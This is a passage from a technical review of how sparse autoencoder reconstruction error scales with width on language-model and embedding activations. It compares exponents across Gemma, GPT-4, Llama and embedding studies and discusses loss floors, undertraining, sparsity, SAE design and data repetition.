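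The same correction affects comparisons with GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues note that the Gemma exponents peak at the relative depth where Gao and colleagues measured 0.181 for GPT-4, and that the peak is within about 0.03 of that value. But 0.181 comes from a fit that includes a loss floor. If the GPT-4 formula is used to compute total loss at 16,384 and 131,072 latents, a straight line through the two values has a slope of only 0.10. Measured the same way, the Gemma exponent of roughly 0.15 is about 50% larger than GPT-4's, and its closeness to 0.181 is a coincidence of using two different methods.

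### Separating dimension from curvature

In Gemma, layers with higher intrinsic dimension also tend to have higher curvature, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues varied the two independently in the experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds. They trained SAEs of every width with the same stopping rule and fresh points at every step, so differences in training data couldn't affect the result.

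Dimension mainly set the rate of improvement, and curvature mattered more for the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents. Zaher and colleagues use this to interpret the Gemma results. In their account, dimension controls how fast the reducible loss falls, while curvature raises the loss floor and so flattens the measured slope.

The synthetic experiment supports the link between dimension and rate better than the link between curvature and a floor. The rate in that experiment is also a slope fitted without a floor, so if curvature had raised a floor that mattered at these widths, it should have flattened the slopes. Curvature had little effect on them. It seems instead to multiply the error by a similar factor at every width, which would raise the error at 4,096 latents without changing the slope.

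### What the layer study leaves open

The Gemma Scope SAEs did not all receive the same amount of training relative to their width. Those with up to 16,000 latents saw 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 saw 8 billion, and those with a million saw 16 billion. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as N^0.65, as they did for GPT-4, and 4 billion were enough at 16,384 latents, the wider SAEs fell short by these amounts:

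| Width | Tokens needed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 10 billion | 8 billion |
| 131,072 | 15 billion | 8 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 60 billion | 16 billion |

Undertraining raises the loss of the widest SAEs, so it flattens the curve and can be mistaken for a floor. It also affects the two models differently. At most layers, the 9B exponents depend on SAEs with 131,072 latents, which had about half the training they needed, whereas the 2B exponents depend on SAEs with 65,536 latents, which had about 80% of what they needed. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider SAE had the higher loss at k = 50 on one of the two text collections.

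Only six layers have a fitted floor. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. A random order would match in both models one time in 36, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong. The fits also left out 9% of the data points, mostly at the two largest widths, because the loss there rose with width or changed in ways the formula doesn't allow.

The curvature score may also reflect things other than curvature. Intrinsic dimension at the six layers is about 15 to 26. A flat patch with 20 dimensions can miss at most a third of the variance of 30 points, but up to 90% of the variance of 200 points. Noise spread over many dimensions would therefore register as curvature. This matters because Gao and colleagues suspected that unstructured noise caused the floor. The synthetic experiment doesn't test the score, because it uses each manifold's known dimension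 and curvature.

More importantly for the choice between discovery and tiling, the study measures the activations of a whole layer, not how SAEs divide their latents among features. Suppose every feature is a single direction whose strength varies, and 20 features are active on each token. The activations would then vary locally in 20 dimensions, even though no feature is a manifold. A wider neighbourhood would include tokens with other active features, which would look like curvature. A layer with many active features could therefore have high scores and a low exponent whether its SAEs were discovering features or tiling manifolds.

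The measured exponents also don't match the theory for tiling a single manifold. For a 15-dimensional manifold, the ideal exponent is about 0.13 if each piece is approximated by a constant and 0.27 if each is approximated by a flat patch, and more dimensions would lower both. The three 2B layers have higher exponents, from 0.38 to 0.40. This isn't surprising for layers that combine many features, but it means the link with geometry is a correlation and doesn't test the tiling formula. The results are consistent with the shape of the activations affecting scaling, but they don't show that extra latents go to finer tiles in the layers with low exponents.

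### Larger language models

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models with the GPT-4 architecture, with k fixed at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their exponents were worse.

One explanation is that larger models represent more rare features. This would lower the exponent only if feature frequencies also fell more slowly with rank, which means a smaller α in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues. Another explanation is that larger models have manifolds with more dimensions, which would lower β. The loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

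Holding k fixed may also contribute. In the GPT-4 formula, the exponent rises from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.22 at k = 128. If a larger model has more active features on each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. Its exponent could therefore be lower even if its features are just as rare and have the same shapes.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, also found that the activations of larger models were harder to reconstruct. With about 32,000 latents and k = 32, their SAEs explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3% in Qwen3-8B. They used only one SAE width for these models, so we can't estimate a scaling exponent from the results.

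The Gemma study offers some evidence that scaling exponents depend on geometry. Zaher and colleagues fitted the relationship between geometry and exponent on the 2B model and used it to predict the exponents in the 9B model. The predictions explained 92–94% of the variation, almost as much as a fit to the 9B model itself. Layers with similar geometry therefore had similar exponents, even though the 9B model is more than four times as large. In a conference abstract, Zaher and colleagues call this "a transferable geometric law", but two models from one family are a narrow basis for a law, and nobody has measured the geometry of the models that Gao and colleagues used. If the pattern holds for those models too, model size would matter mainly by changing whatever the geometric scores track, which could still be the number of active features.

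### Text-embedding models

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 to 12,288 latents on embeddings of whole scientific abstracts instead of individual tokens. They used about 272,000 abstracts in astrophysics and 153,000 in machine learning.

| Sparsity level (k) | Exponent, astrophysics | Exponent, machine learning |
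|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

O'Neill and colleagues did not fit a floor, so their range of 0.12 to 0.18 is not directly comparable with the 0.181 for GPT-4 at k = 50, despite the apparent agreement. A straight line through the GPT-4 formula at the same two end widths has a slope of about 0.12 for k = 64, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the embeddings. By this measure, the loss falls somewhat faster with width for the embeddings.

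It's hard to say why. The embedding SAEs were trained for about 13,200 steps of 1,024 abstracts, which is about 50 passes over the astrophysics abstracts and about 90 over the machine learning abstracts, while the GPT-4 SAEs in the width series were trained until the loss converged. The curves are also noisy. At k = 128, the astrophysics error rose slightly when the width increased from 4,608 to 6,144 latents.

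At k = 128, the exponents for the two subjects differed by 0.05, almost as much as the whole range in the table, even though the embedding model, SAE design and widths were the same. The exponent therefore describes a network's activations on particular data, and may not carry over to other text. In Gemma, measuring the SAEs' errors on Wikipedia articles instead of general web text typically changed the exponent by less than 0.005. However, that test changed only the evaluation data, while O'Neill and colleagues changed the training data too.

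### Fixed k and fixed penalties

TopK SAEs keep the same number of active latents at every width, but ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty may not. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same six penalties for ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but sets a target of 80 or 160 active latents for its BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

If a wider SAE also activates more latents, part of its improvement comes from the extra active latents. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) includes ReLU SAEs of several widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one group, L0 rose from 122 at 4,096 latents to 192 at 65,536, while the squared error fell from 2.60 to 1.84. Without correcting for the change in L0, the slope is 0.125. Interpolating between two of the wider SAEs gives an error of about 2.13 at an L0 of 122, which reduces the slope to about 0.07, so more than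 40% of the apparent benefit of width came from the change in sparsity.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains that BatchTopK SAEs switch to a single threshold after training. The number of active latents on new text can then differ from the k fixed during training, so researchers need to report the L0 they measured.

### TopK, ReLU and other designs

Gao and colleagues found that, at 128 active latents, the loss falls faster as width increases for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. The network is the same in both cases, so the exponent must depend at least partly on the SAE design.

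Part of the gap comes from shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. When Gao and colleagues kept the same active latents but recalculated their values, the ReLU error fell noticeably, but TopK remained better, so the choice of active latents and decoder directions must matter too. This fits with the two designs tiling a manifold differently, but the comparison wasn't designed to test that. Gao and colleagues did not measure a slope for JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope, so we can't convert a Gemma exponent into a TopK one.

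Some SAE designs don't always improve with width. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained SAEs on image models. Test error fell as width increased on COCO, a varied set of photographs, but rose for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CUB, a set of bird photographs. The rise must come from training or from poor generalisation to new images, so it isn't evidence about how many features the image model has.

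Width overstates the number of usable latents when some are dead or duplicated. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small ReLU SAEs with about 32 active latents had, on average, 161 dead and 6 duplicated latents at a width of 3,072, and 357 dead and 845 duplicated at 6,144. Doubling the width therefore increased the number of usable latents by only 70%. For the same fall in loss, the exponent would be about 30% higher if calculated from usable latents instead of all latents.

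### Training length

Training SAEs to convergence gives a different exponent from training them to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. If tokens to convergence grow as N^0.65 and compute per token grows in proportion to N, total compute grows as N^1.65. A reducible loss that falls as N^−0.181 would then fall as compute^−0.11. O'Neill and colleagues report compute exponents of 0.11 to 0.16 and width exponents of 0.12 to 0.18. Although these ranges overlap, the first describes how loss changes with compute and the second how it changes with width.

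Many studies do neither and train every width on the same number of tokens. Experiments by Koriagin and colleagues show how much this can distort the slope. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, at four widths from about 16,000 to 128,000 latents and with three training budgets. The slopes in the table are calculated from the unexplained variance of the narrowest and widest SAEs.

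| Training budget | Unexplained, 16,000 latents | Unexplained, 128,000 latents | Slope without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million activations | 36.1% | 32.7% | 0.05 |
| 640 million | 34.8% | 28.9% | 0.09 |
| 1.28 billion | 34.7% | 28.0% | 0.10 |

The slope doubled because the wider SAEs improved more with longer training. Between the last two budgets, the narrowest SAE improved by less than 0.1 percentage points and the widest by almost 0.9. The widest may still have been improving, so even a slope of 0.10 could be too low for fully trained SAEs.

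### How much distinct data wider SAEs need

Storing activations takes a lot of disk space, so researchers often save a limited number and train on them repeatedly. Koriagin and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many distinct activations an SAE needs. For each width and budget, they compared eight sizes of stored data, from entirely fresh activations to a small set used 128 times, for a total of 96 training runs.

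Reconstruction improved quickly as the stored set grew and then levelled off. At the largest budget, the amount needed to come within half a percentage point of the best result doubled with each doubling of width:

| Width | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million |

A stored set of fixed size therefore limits wide SAEs more than narrow ones. With a budget of 128 million activations, of which only a million were distinct, the 32,000-latent SAE explained 58.7% of the variance and the 64,000-latent SAE explained 58.6%. The slope from 16,000 to 64,000 latents was about 0.01, compared with 0.05 when no activations were repeated.

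They summarised the results in a scaling law with separate terms for width and data:

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 N^−0.486 − 0.440 T^−0.477

These constants match the measured values when N is in thousands of latents and T is in millions of activations. T is the effective amount of data, which counts repeated activations at a discount. If an SAE sees U distinct activations once and then repeats them R times, the formula is:

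T = U [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, and R* sets how many repeats are useful. A few repeats count almost as much as fresh data, but repeats far beyond R* add almost nothing. The fitted R* falls from about 24 at 16,000 latents to 8 at 128,000. If an SAE sees 160 million distinct activations eight times, this is equivalent to seeing about 1.13 billion fresh activations at 16,000 latents, but about 0.91 billion at 128,000.

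The law has a width exponent of 0.486, which is five to ten times as large as the slopes fitted without a floor. Most of the difference comes from the law's ceiling of 76% explained variance, which is equivalent to a loss floor of 24%. The best SAE reached 72%, so the ceiling is an extrapolation from widths that span a factor of eight.

Extra latents would require more data whether they represent rarer features or tile a manifold, so we can't tell from the need for more data which they do. An SAE needs more activations to encounter rarer features. When more latents tile a manifold, each tile covers a smaller region, and placing them all accurately takes more data. The amount of data needed also depends on the type of text. At 32,000 latents and a budget of 640 million activations, mathematical text required 80 million distinct activations and Python code required 40 million.

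### What a fair comparison needs

To attribute a difference in exponents to the networks, researchers have to rule out differences in how they trained and measured the SAEs:

| Choice | What to hold fixed or report |
|---|---|
| Width | The same range, with at least four widths and a count of live latents at each |
| Sparsity | The same measured L0 at every width, repeated for several values |
| SAE design | One design throughout, or a separate curve for each |
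| Training | Enough at every width that more training would barely change the loss |
| Data | The same text and context length, with more distinct activations for wider SAEs |
| Loss | The same formula and the same treatment of extreme activations |
| Fit | The exponent with and without a floor, and its spread over repeated runs |

Context length is on the list because Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. They used passages of 64 tokens, while newer studies often use 1,024 or more.

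Four widths are the minimum because, at a fixed k, a power law with a floor has three unknowns. Three widths can determine them but can't show whether the formula is right. The estimated exponent is also very sensitive to small errors. At Koriagin and colleagues' largest budget, the three widest SAEs left 31.90%, 29.70% and 28.03% of the variance unexplained. A power law with a floor that passes through all three points has an exponent of 0.40. If the widest SAE had left 28.33% instead, the exponent would be 0.68. A slightly undertrained SAE could easily cause an error of that size, and Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

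Sparsity is the hardest setting to match across networks, because the same k may be more than a small model needs and less than a large one needs. It is better to plot the exponent against k for each model rather than comparing them at a single k. If the larger model's exponent is lower at every k, sparsity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If its curve has the same shape but is shifted toward higher k, the larger model may just have more features active at once.
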